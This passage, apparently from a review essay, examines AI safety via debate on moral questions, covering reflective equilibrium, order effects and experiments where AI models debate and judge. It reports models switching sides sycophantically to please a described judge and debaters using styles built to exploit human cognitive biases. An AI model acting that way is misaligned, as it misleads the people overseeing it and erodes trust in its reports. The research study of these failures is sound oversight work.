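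Defenders reply that such judgements should be removed during the process, when all the relevant theories are being considered, because excluding them beforehand would mean assuming the answers to some of the questions at issue. They also compare the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings. That is a fair defence of the method, because any method can fail when the person using it will not revise a belief. It is less comforting to people who have to rely on the verdict. They need the judge to hold some other judgement that conflicts with the bad one, as the employer who sorted résumés by name without noticing it presumably did. If a prejudice runs through all of a judge's views, a debater who argues against it has nothing to appeal to.

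Rawls's own rules may make this worse, because they allow people to set aside judgements they make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes critics of that rule who imagine someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint pull towards equality. If he discards that hesitant judgement at the start, he loses the part of his outlook that might have led him to better views. A debater who wants to change such a person's mind should therefore look for the things he half believes, and the judge should allow it.

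Peter Singer objected in 2005 that many considered judgements are left over from our evolutionary past. In his example, most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of several, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain-imaging experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) had found more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge one. Singer concluded that people recoil from the push because people could already kill at close quarters a million years ago, while killing someone by throwing a switch has been possible for only a century or two. He saw no moral importance in that difference, and thought moral theory should not give such reactions a central place.

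An AI debater could easily make the same move against a judge's sympathy for B by explaining where the sympathy comes from. The judge can examine this explanation like any other factual claim, but it undermines her judgement only with the further value premise that a reaction with this origin deserves no weight. She may reject that premise. Evolution presumably also helped shape people's concern for their children, and she may still think that concern deserves weight.

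Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the method can accommodate Singer's argument, since a person can consider the evolutionary explanation along with everything else and revise her judgements if it convinces her. Singer, exasperated, wrote that a method which can absorb any criticism of its methods is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the charge but denies that the method is empty, because it forbids declaring a class of judgements justified before the process begins or excluding a class of considered judgements from it. For a debate, this means that the judge should hear both Singer's argument and the reply, but the method does not determine her conclusion.

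### Whether there is one end point

A further problem is that the order of the cases can determine the verdict of the judge who chose both C and F. Suppose she keeps the linear score and adjusts her later judgments to fit her earlier ones. If she hears about C and D first, she settles on a w above 0.73, gives the kidney to A, and dismisses her later sympathy for F as a bias toward people who have waited. If she hears about E and F first, she settles on a w below 0.71, gives the kidney to B, and decides that D had earned his one year after all. She reaches equilibrium both times, with the same facts and cases.

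Rawls conceded that the course of a person's reflection might affect which principles they settle on, and that even one person might have no unique equilibrium. Experiments have found that the order in which cases are presented can affect even professional philosophers' judgments. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that a person who knows about order effects can allow for them, and that reflection can support a belief even if it could have supported a different one equally well. The judge could reverse the order of the cases, as Kovařík and Carey would reverse the order of the speakers, but if her verdict changed, she still would not know who should get the kidney.

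Perhaps both routes would lead her to the same views if she reflected for long enough. If they didn't, anyone who holds that a person's true values are those she would have after ideal reflection would face two candidates for her true values. They would then need to say what ideal reflection is. Reaching settled views can't be enough, because brainwashing produces them too.

Requiring complete information seems natural, and it would remove mistakes like the 20-year estimate. But the judge could know everything about every patient and still not know what w should be, just as learning A's true prospects did not tell her. Even if she eventually learns everything, the order in which she learns it may affect how she interprets it. And a being that knew every relevant fact would be so unlike her that she might reasonably wonder why its preferences should count as hers.

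A person could reflect on a moral question in whatever way she now thinks best. But people are often unsure how to reflect, for example how far a simple principle should outweigh a strong reaction to a case. If her current view of method is final, she also can't discover that the method is bad, although people do abandon a way of thinking when they see that it would make them stop caring about something they treasure. She could instead use the method she would choose after reflecting well, but that is circular. The test is also too easy to pass, since converts to a cult usually approve of how they were converted.

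The end points may still be close together, and even if they are far apart, they may agree on a great deal. Every judge with a w between 0 and 1 gives the kidney to a patient who would gain more years and has also waited longer, so a debate can settle that case for all of them by establishing those two facts. Choosing between A and B is harder because each is ahead on one count. If some of the people the judge could become on reflection would choose A and others B, there is no hidden fact about her own values for a debater to uncover. A realist can still say that one answer is correct. Someone who thinks that values come from the person who holds them should say that she has to choose, and that her choice partly decides what her values are. Irving and colleagues' rules let a debater argue that a question cannot be decided, and a debater could honestly argue that here.

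## What AI debaters do with moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer

Two judges who know the same facts can give a donated kidney to different patients, and a researcher cannot mark either one wrong. This makes it hard to test whether debate works on such questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell explain that people want debate for questions with no other source of truth, because if they had one they would train AI systems on it directly. But without a source of truth, researchers cannot measure how often debate gives the correct answer. Irving and Askell advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and moving towards value questions later. Researchers who start with value questions have to measure something other than accuracy.

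### Tests that need no known answer

Kovařík and Carey's test of reversing the speaking order does not require a known answer. Researchers can extend it to other things that should not affect the judge's decision, such as who argues for which side. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the daughter may keep telling her father that his wife is at the shops. They hold four debates, so that each defends the lie once as first speaker and once as second. The table shows what three judges would decide.

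| Who defends the lie | Who speaks first | Judge who follows the answer | Judge who always prefers Alice | Judge who always prefers the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | She may lie | She may lie | She may not |
| Alice | Bob | She may lie | She may lie | She may lie |
| Bob | Bob | She may lie | She may not | She may not |
| Bob | Alice | She may lie | She may not | She may lie |

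Irving and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that speaking order might matter, and suggested several remedies. The debaters could make their statements at the same time. The judge could read two debates, with the order reversed in the second, and decide who did better overall, though she would have twice as much to read. Or, if judges can give scores, the disadvantaged speaker could start with a few extra points, as the second player does in Go.

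If a judge reaches the same verdict in all four debates, the verdict does not depend on the speaking order or on who argued better. It may not depend on the debates at all, since a judge who had already made up her mind would also say "she may lie" four times. To rule that out, researchers have to ask for the judge's opinion beforehand.

Irving and colleagues say that debate is not working if, at the end, each new statement still swings the judge to the other side. A judge who weighed years of life against years of waiting moved towards patient A after one pair of comparison cases and towards patient B after the next, so a verdict at either point would only have reflected where the debaters stopped. A stable opinion is a better sign, but a judge's opinion can also stop changing because the judge is bored or because the debaters have missed the argument that would have changed it.

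For some questions, researchers know part of the truth, such as that an applicant's name should make no difference. Irving and Askell propose repeating the résumé experiment with a few steps of debate before the judge decides. They think a debater who used the name as an argument might sound so obviously racist that some judges would stop discriminating. A smaller gap between the names would suggest that debate had reduced a bias, but the gap would also close if the debaters persuaded judges to reject everyone. Unlike the original employers, the judges would also know they were in an experiment.

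Researchers can also ask a human judge who changed her mind the same question some weeks after the debate. If she has gone back to her old view, the debate probably moved her by its momentum or eloquence. If she hasn't, she may still endorse the reasons, or she may have forgotten them and remember only which side she took. Even a lasting change of mind may be mistaken, since people can hold mistaken views for decades.

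### Debaters who choose their side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on questions without a known answer, with AI models in every role. They were responding to earlier experiments that treated whichever debater defended the wrong answer as the liar. Lying also requires believing that what one says is false, and a debater that holds a mistaken view might defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. Although researchers can't tell which debater is right on a moral question, they can tell which one is defending the answer it would have given anyway.

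Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions. Most were short scenarios with two possible actions, and 50 were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question five times to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) and asked for a clear stance in no more than 50 words. They took each model's most common answer as its view, then reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model was inconsistent, leaving 145.

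The filter removed more than half of the questions, and probably the hardest ones. Some of the remaining questions are barely dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, or whether a judge should accept a bribe. Others are more difficult, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. The set mixes questions that divide people with questions on which almost everyone agrees, even though no dataset supplies an official answer.

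For each question, Carro and colleagues then described a judge who would oppose the model's view. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. They told the model to convince this judge and let it choose which side to defend, and the opponent had to take the other. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round. In simultaneous debates, neither saw the other's argument until the round was over, and the debaters argued both sides in turn. The baseline was consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer without an opponent, though here the judge could ask questions between statements.

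A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues told it to be objective and did not ask it to play the character they had described to the debaters. So a debater might prepare for a vindictive judge but face one that had been told to be objective.

When choosing a side to argue, all four models often abandoned their own view if it conflicted with the description of the judge. They did so far less often when Carro and colleagues gave no description, and the difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often when they didn't.

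Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to say what its listener already thinks or wants to hear. The models also had a simpler reason, since they were instructed to win and arguing for the answer the judge already favours might help them do so. Either way, it is a problem for the 2018 design, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both pick the answer the judge favours, she hears no case for the other one. Carro and colleagues avoided this only by forcing the opponent to take the remaining side.

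Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If the judge favored neither speaking position, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and chance alone would keep the total between roughly 128 and 162 about 95% of the time. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

The format also affected which model looked more persuasive. Carro and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Gemini scored −54 and GPT-4o −60 in sequential debates, but in simultaneous debates Gemini fell to −88 and GPT-4o rose to −35. The strongest debater, o3, scored about 110 in both formats. It won between 61% and 80% of its simultaneous debates against each of the other models, even though the models swapped sides. Some verdicts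 therefore depended on which model was arguing. The 2018 proposal tries to prevent this by having a system debate a copy of itself.

**Arguing for one's own view.** Carro and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for debates in which it defended its own view and debates in which it opposed it. All four models had higher ratings when defending their own view, and consultants also won more often when they did so. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

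The judge's own opinions may also explain this. When judging the same question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side on average in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, 85.9% of sequential debates and 77.7% of consultancies. (With two sides to choose from, the lowest possible figure is 50%.) Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs had a substantial influence. If it already thought that judges should not take bribes, a debater arguing against bribery would tend to win, and that debater would usually be defending its own view as well. The debater's apparent conviction might then have done nothing to help it win.

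Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's views beforehand and leave this to later work. A better test would measure those views first, then use questions on which the judge and the debater hold opposite views. If debaters still did better when defending their own view, the judge's agreement could not explain the result.

Carro and colleagues also gave another model, GPT-5, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question, without saying which one matched the debater's own view. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument *against* that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each).

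Carro and colleagues call this a paradox. They suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this carries over to AI systems. The two results also come from different tasks: Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided which stance was right, while GPT-5 compared single arguments for qualities such as clarity. A debater that defends bribery has to work harder, and a reader can admire its argument without being convinced. If human judges reward the argument that looks better, as people often do, they could reward the side that the debater would normally reject.

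### What a debater's "belief" is

In these experiments, a model's belief is an answer that it gives consistently, even when the question is reworded. Carro and colleagues admit that this is a relatively weak measure. They did not allow neutral answers, so a model with no settled view still had to pick a side, and it might pick the same one each time because of a habit learned in training. Some researchers instead look at whether a model keeps defending its position under pressure. By that standard, models that changed sides to please a vindictive judge had shallow beliefs. Carro and colleagues reply that their instructions gave the models conflicting aims, since a model could not always both keep its view and do its best to win.

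Even a perfect measure of what a debater believes would not show whether the belief is true. Researchers can check whether a model's beliefs tend to be true on factual questions, but not on moral ones, and any advantage debaters have when arguing for what they believe helps whichever view the model holds. If training has given it a mistaken view about how much to defer to the wishes of people with dementia, it will argue best for that view. Debating a copy of itself doesn't help, because both hold the same view and one has to argue against it.

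The four models seem to have shared many views. For example, in every scenario where keeping a promise meant breaking the law, they consistently chose to obey the law. Someone who wants the best case for keeping the promise might not get it from any of them, or might get a polished version from a debater that would never choose that option.

### Models that discuss dilemmas with one another

In other experiments, several models discuss a dilemma until they agree, with no judge to persuade. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. From 3,272 posts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen selected the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash give verdicts and reasons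 for up to four rounds, and told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement.

When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the posts, depending on the pair, and still disagreed after four rounds on 9% to 17%. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict, doing so in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. In their discussions with GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict 28.2% of the time and Gemini 41.2%.

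GPT-4.1 seemed the firmest of the three models when they answered simultaneously, but the most easily led when they spoke in turn. In the sequential discussions, nearly 90% ended in agreement in the first round if Claude went first, compared with only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each time GPT-4.1 had already seen a verdict in the same round, its odds of giving that verdict were multiplied by about nine. For Claude the figure was 1.03, which is practically no effect.

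When all three models spoke in turn, they reached agreement on virtually every post, although Sachdeva and van Nuenen had chosen the posts because people disagreed about them. The speaking order could influence the verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the discussions cleared the person who wrote the post, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Such a consensus may reflect little more than the opinion of whichever model spoke early.

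Expecting a discussion changed Gemini's judgements. On its own, it judged the writer of a post not to be at fault in about 27% of cases. In the first round of a simultaneous discussion, before it had seen another model's opinion, that rose to about 51%. Its first verdict in a discussion matched the one it gave alone on only 53% to 54% of the posts, compared with 85% to 87% for GPT-4.1.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked for signs that the models had influenced one another's reasons. They used another AI model to label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models disagreed at first and later agreed, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. A model may have been persuaded by a value it had neglected, or it may have switched verdicts and then written an explanation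 to match. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because GPT-4.1 tended to follow the previous speaker. The labels are also rough, because those chosen by the labelling model and a human annotator overlapped by only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Discussion can change AI models' moral judgments even when all the participants start with the same outlook. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion between two or three copies of the same model. In dilemmas where someone must harm a person directly to help others, such as pushing one man to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. All six models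 became more accepting of harm for the greater good, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three.

This fails the test of whether irrelevant changes affect the verdict, since the question and the model were the same in both conditions. Someone who favours debate could answer that the copies found better arguments together than any of them had found alone. The ratings can't show whether the shift was an improvement. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being, would probably say it was, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means would call it a decline.

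Groups of people also shift toward accepting such harms, and Keshmirian and colleagues cite evidence that they do so because they give more weight to consequences. The models varied more. Some groups seemed to care less about breaking moral rules, while GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule only when that produced the best outcome. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding a dissenting voice to such groups, similar to an opposing debater, but they did not test whether it would reverse the shift.

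## How judges' beliefs and biases shape the verdict

In the debates between AI models, another AI model gave the verdict. The 2018 proposal allows for a human judge, who has opinions of her own, finds some speakers more impressive than others and gets tired. Debaters trained only to win will learn whatever persuades her, so her verdict is of little use unless good arguments persuade her more than bad ones do.

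### The judge as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate could make an employer fairer if she would stop preferring white-sounding names once somebody pointed out the preference. Another employer with the same preference likes hearing things that support it, so debaters can win by telling him such things, and his verdicts become less fair. Irving and Askell infer that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it.

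Whether debate reduces or increases a judge's bias could depend on how the judge responds to argument. Suppose two employers are each 10 percentage points more likely to interview an applicant with a white-sounding name, and each exchange between the debaters multiplies this gap by a fixed number. If the number is 0.8 for one employer, her gap shrinks to about 5 points after three exchanges. If it is 1.2 for the other, his gap grows to about 17 points. For a judge whose number is close to 1, debate makes little difference.

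Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". They warn that a very large range of judges may fall in the middle, or that the threshold may differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility seems likely in ethics. For example, a woman may readily admit that she has been unfair to a colleague but be unable to consider that she has been unfair to her father. Irving and Askell do not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

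### Belief bias

A judge can fall below the threshold because of belief bias, the tendency to judge arguments by their conclusions. For example, someone might argue that everything that calms a patient is good for him, that whisky calms this patient, and that whisky is therefore good for him. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. People who find the conclusion absurd still tend to call the reasoning bad. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people only whether conclusions followed from the premises. Participants accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

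People are often right to be suspicious of an argument with an incredible conclusion. Anyone who reads a proof that 1 equals 2 should look for the mistake, and reflective equilibrium allows a person to reject a principle because it clashes with a judgement she is sure of. But people tend to look for mistakes only when they dislike the conclusion. In a debate, this helps whoever defends the judge's existing opinion, because she accepts that debater's weak arguments, while the opponent has to be right and also overcome her suspicion.

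In a 1979 experiment that resembled a debate, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing, and they reported holding their original views more strongly after reading both. Later researchers have often found the same bias in how people judge evidence, but without the strengthening of views.

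People have more to lose when a conclusion touches their identity or morals. If the daughter accepts that she should not lie to her father, she also has to accept that she has wronged him every evening for months. A person who changes her mind about a vaccine or the death penalty may have to explain herself to her friends. The bias is also harder to diagnose on moral questions. A judge who rejects an argument because its moral conclusion strikes her as plainly wrong may be protecting herself, or she may be using a considered judgement as Rawls recommended.

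### Correcting judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who had earlier studied whether AI debaters argue better for their own views, tested whether debate can change the minds of mistaken judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their experiment with 507 people in five arrangements. The researchers wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these planes never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

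About half of the judges began with the correct general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one. Each judge chose a statement and said how confident she was. Some judges then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which took three short turns each, while others had a consultancy. Each judge then chose again.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

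The improvement from 41% to 57.6% is encouraging, but judges who answer at random are right half the time, so a debate could raise accuracy from 41% to 50% just by making mistaken judges doubt themselves. The final 57.6% is also within the range that guessing would usually produce with roughly a hundred judges in each arrangement, which is about 40% to 60%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

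Carro and colleagues also asked some judges, after the debate, about a different point within the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the answers given before the debate. The evidence that the correction spread to related beliefs is weak, because the two figures concern different questions and the result did not differ significantly from chance. Confident judges were right more often. Among judges who had read a debate on the point they were asked about, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

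Supersonic aircraft are not a subject on which many people have taken sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose one on which they had. They recruited 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and took a single side, right half the time, in the consultancies. Judges could ask questions in both. (Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.)

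| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single AI. About half of that gap comes from mainstream judges getting worse after consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.2), although a chart caption in the same paper gives p < 0.01.

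A single persuasive consultant can easily mislead a judge. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions. Consultants were more persuasive when they were right, as judges who started with the wrong answer and heard a consultant argue for the right one switched in 74.7% of sessions. Consultancy also left judges poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. On the Brier score, where lower is better and always saying "50%" scores 0.25, judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

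The equal gains of the two groups are only limited evidence against the amplifier hypothesis, which predicts that debate would widen the gap between them. The sceptics differed from the mainstream judges in outlook but started out almost as accurate. A strong believer in masks, for example, can easily get a claim about the weaknesses of homemade masks wrong. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about judges who start out badly wrong.

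Debate corrected judges less often when they were confident in their wrong answer. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and low confidence, 61.5% switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the confident judges (41.9%), though the difference from debate could be chance. A judge with a mistaken moral conviction would presumably be among the confident ones.

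The AI judges in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues gave the amplifier hypothesis its closest test. The experimenters told some copies of each model to hold the correct general belief and others to hold the wrong one, and then showed them the debates. The table gives their accuracy before and after. (The figures in the middle column for GPT-5.2 and Gemini follow from the overall averages, because the two groups were the same size.)

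| AI judge | Given the correct belief | Given the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

The same debates improved the judgments of well-informed copies of Claude and GPT-5.2 but worsened those of misinformed copies. Gemini's judgments improved in both groups, but four in five of its misinformed copies still gave the wrong answer.

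The instructions asked these judges to answer from their assigned point of view, but to change it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its assigned mistake may only have been following its instructions. Models without an assigned belief also gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that just missed significance), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. If so, judges who already know the relevant facts would gain little from it.

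### Style and speaking order

Debaters can also win by how they speak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models argue about four detective stories, with one debater accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The judges were 369 people who had not read the story. Each read one debate and said who they thought was the culprit, and they earned a small bonus if they were right.

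In most of the 68 debates, one debater used a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. For example, people tend to mistake length for thoroughness and technical language for expertise, and they often cling to first impressions or miss gaps in the logic. Sometimes the debater with the true answer used the style and sometimes their opponent did, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

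Judges chose a side about 17 percentage points more often when it used one of the four styles than when its opponent did, though the facts of the case were the same. Using a style therefore moved verdicts towards that side by half that difference, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each style seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant alone, and the study doesn't show which style matters most.

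Liu and colleagues kept a stylised debate only if it shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI models towards the side using the style and shifted none away. The average persuasive speech may therefore have a smaller effect than the ones they kept. But training debaters would also select for persuasiveness, with far more attempts. On the other hand, only one debater in each pair used a style, and if both were trained, their persuasiveness might cancel out.

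Judges who spotted the tactic resisted it better. The 88 who correctly said which side had used a style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But resisting a style doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict, because the side using it was right in half of the stylised debates.

Judges named the culprit correctly 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. This 22-point gap is about as large as the full difference that the most effective style seemed to make. Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an AI judge, which preferred the last speaker. There is serious doubt that speaking order caused the gap, however, because the order was fixed for each story. The truthful debater always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two in which that debater spoke first may have been easier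 to solve.

### From known answers to moral questions

All three experiments used questions with known answers. Experts had checked the COVID-19 claims, the detective stories came with solutions, and Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, though no experts verified them. When a judge changed her mind, the experimenters could therefore call it a correction or a mistake. If the daughter's brother changed his mind after a debate about lying to their father, they would have no known answer to check his new view against.

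The findings on style probably carry over to moral questions. A long or technical speech can impress a judge on any subject, and a judge of a moral question has less evidence to check it against. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A dispute about how much honesty matters has no physical evidence to cite.

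The gains from debate carry over less well to moral questions. In the COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues found that producing evidence against the other side was by far the debaters' most common way of persuading. A debater can do the same with the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as how many years a patient would gain from a kidney. But the experiments give no reason to expect debate to improve how a judge weighs those years. Irving and Askell hope that skill in judging arguments might transfer between fields even where knowledge does not. If so, good judges of factual claims might also be good judges of moral arguments, but none of the three experiments tests this.

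Even professional philosophers, whose job includes assessing moral arguments, can be swayed by the order in which they hear cases. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities standard puzzle cases, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, and varied the order. The order changed all three groups' answers by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The judge who weighed years of life against years of waiting had the same problem, since she reached a different rule depending on which pair of patients she heard about first.

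In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effects of order and wording by making participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects didn't shrink. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issues, or that they had already held a stable opinion, were no more resistant than the others.

Time to think and a good education in ethics are evidently not enough to keep the order of cases from affecting people's judgments. But the participants read the cases alone, with nobody arguing with them. In a debate, an opponent could tell the judge that she would have answered differently if she had heard the cases in reverse order. That might help her, but it hasn't been comparably tested.

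Jonathan Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding raises a different worry, that reasons may not have produced the verdict. In interviews around 2000, he and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who choose to sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. Whenever they gave a reason, such as the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded it. Many students admitted they could not explain their view but kept it anyway. Haidt concluded that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that people find the reasons afterwards. A debater could therefore refute every reason such a judge gives without changing the verdict.

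Critics think the students did have reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people simply did not believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. Others appealed to a norm against incest that does not depend on harm. Once the researchers excluded both groups, hardly anyone remained who condemned the act without a reason. A judge who seems stubborn and gives no reason may therefore still have one. She may have a factual doubt that she has not put into words, which a patient debater could bring out and answer, or a value premise that she thinks needs no further support.

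### Choosing, training and combining judges

Irving and Askell take encouragement from research on forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They could select people whose verdicts match those of experts or of people who had more time to think.

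Forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened, but moral verdicts never get such a check. Choosing judges by their agreement with ethicists may just select people who weigh moral considerations as ethicists do. Irving and Askell cite research by Graham and colleagues suggesting that people's political views differ because they put different weights on the same basic moral considerations. If so, excluding judges who seem biased could mean excluding people with one set of weights. It would be safer to exclude people whose verdicts change with the speaking order or an applicant's name, since nobody defends letting those affect a verdict. Judges with a consistent prejudice would still pass this test.

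Liu and colleagues propose checklists for training. Before giving a verdict, the judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the logic holds, and how each side answered the other's objections. Liu and colleagues cite research in which similar measures reduced variation between courtroom judges. With less variation, the verdict depends less on who is judging, but it isn't necessarily better, because a checklist could make every judge overlook the same thing. Irving and Askell consider restricting debaters to calm, factual language, but they acknowledge that people might judge emotional debates better than calm ones.

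Debate can also be set up so that judges have less to decide. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a plan for arguing that an AI system is safe, relies on recursive debate, in which the debaters repeatedly narrow their disagreement and the judge decides only the last small question. If that question is whether a nurse's note is genuine, the judge may not know which conclusion the note supports, so belief bias is less likely to affect the decision. In a moral debate, though, the last question may be whether to accept the value premise itself.

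In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues calculated group verdicts from answers that judges had already given individually. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Other judges read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, a gain that was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Irving and Askell had warned that majority voting can make weakly good judgement strong and weakly bad judgement worse.

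Discussion among AI judges can replace right answers with wrong ones. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time during discussion, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Seven copies did no better than three. Panels that mixed different models and assigned backgrounds did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven such judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they cannot say which helped. Extra judges seem to help when they make different mistakes, so adding people who grew up with the same moral blind spot would probably help little.

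Irving has since taken up these problems at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where he is chief scientist. The institute's 2025 research agenda on human judges, *Cognitive Science*, lists moral blind spots beside limited attention and faulty reasoning as causes of systematic error, which runs in a consistent direction and so doesn't average out. It calls for experiments on weighting judges' answers by confidence, pooling them, and allowing discussion and extra time. It also assumes that the quality of each AI output is knowable in theory, for instance because the consequences are unambiguously good or bad, which excludes the hardest moral questions.

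The institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to tolerate judges' mistakes that nobody can locate. Suppose researchers believe that the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions but don't know which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark at most 1% of all possible questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

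Bob wins by marking a single judgement if Alice's whole case depends on it. If she has thirty independent considerations and needs only half of them, she can lose several and still win. In the ideal version, she wins exactly when her argument would hold even if the judge's mistakes fell in the worst possible places.

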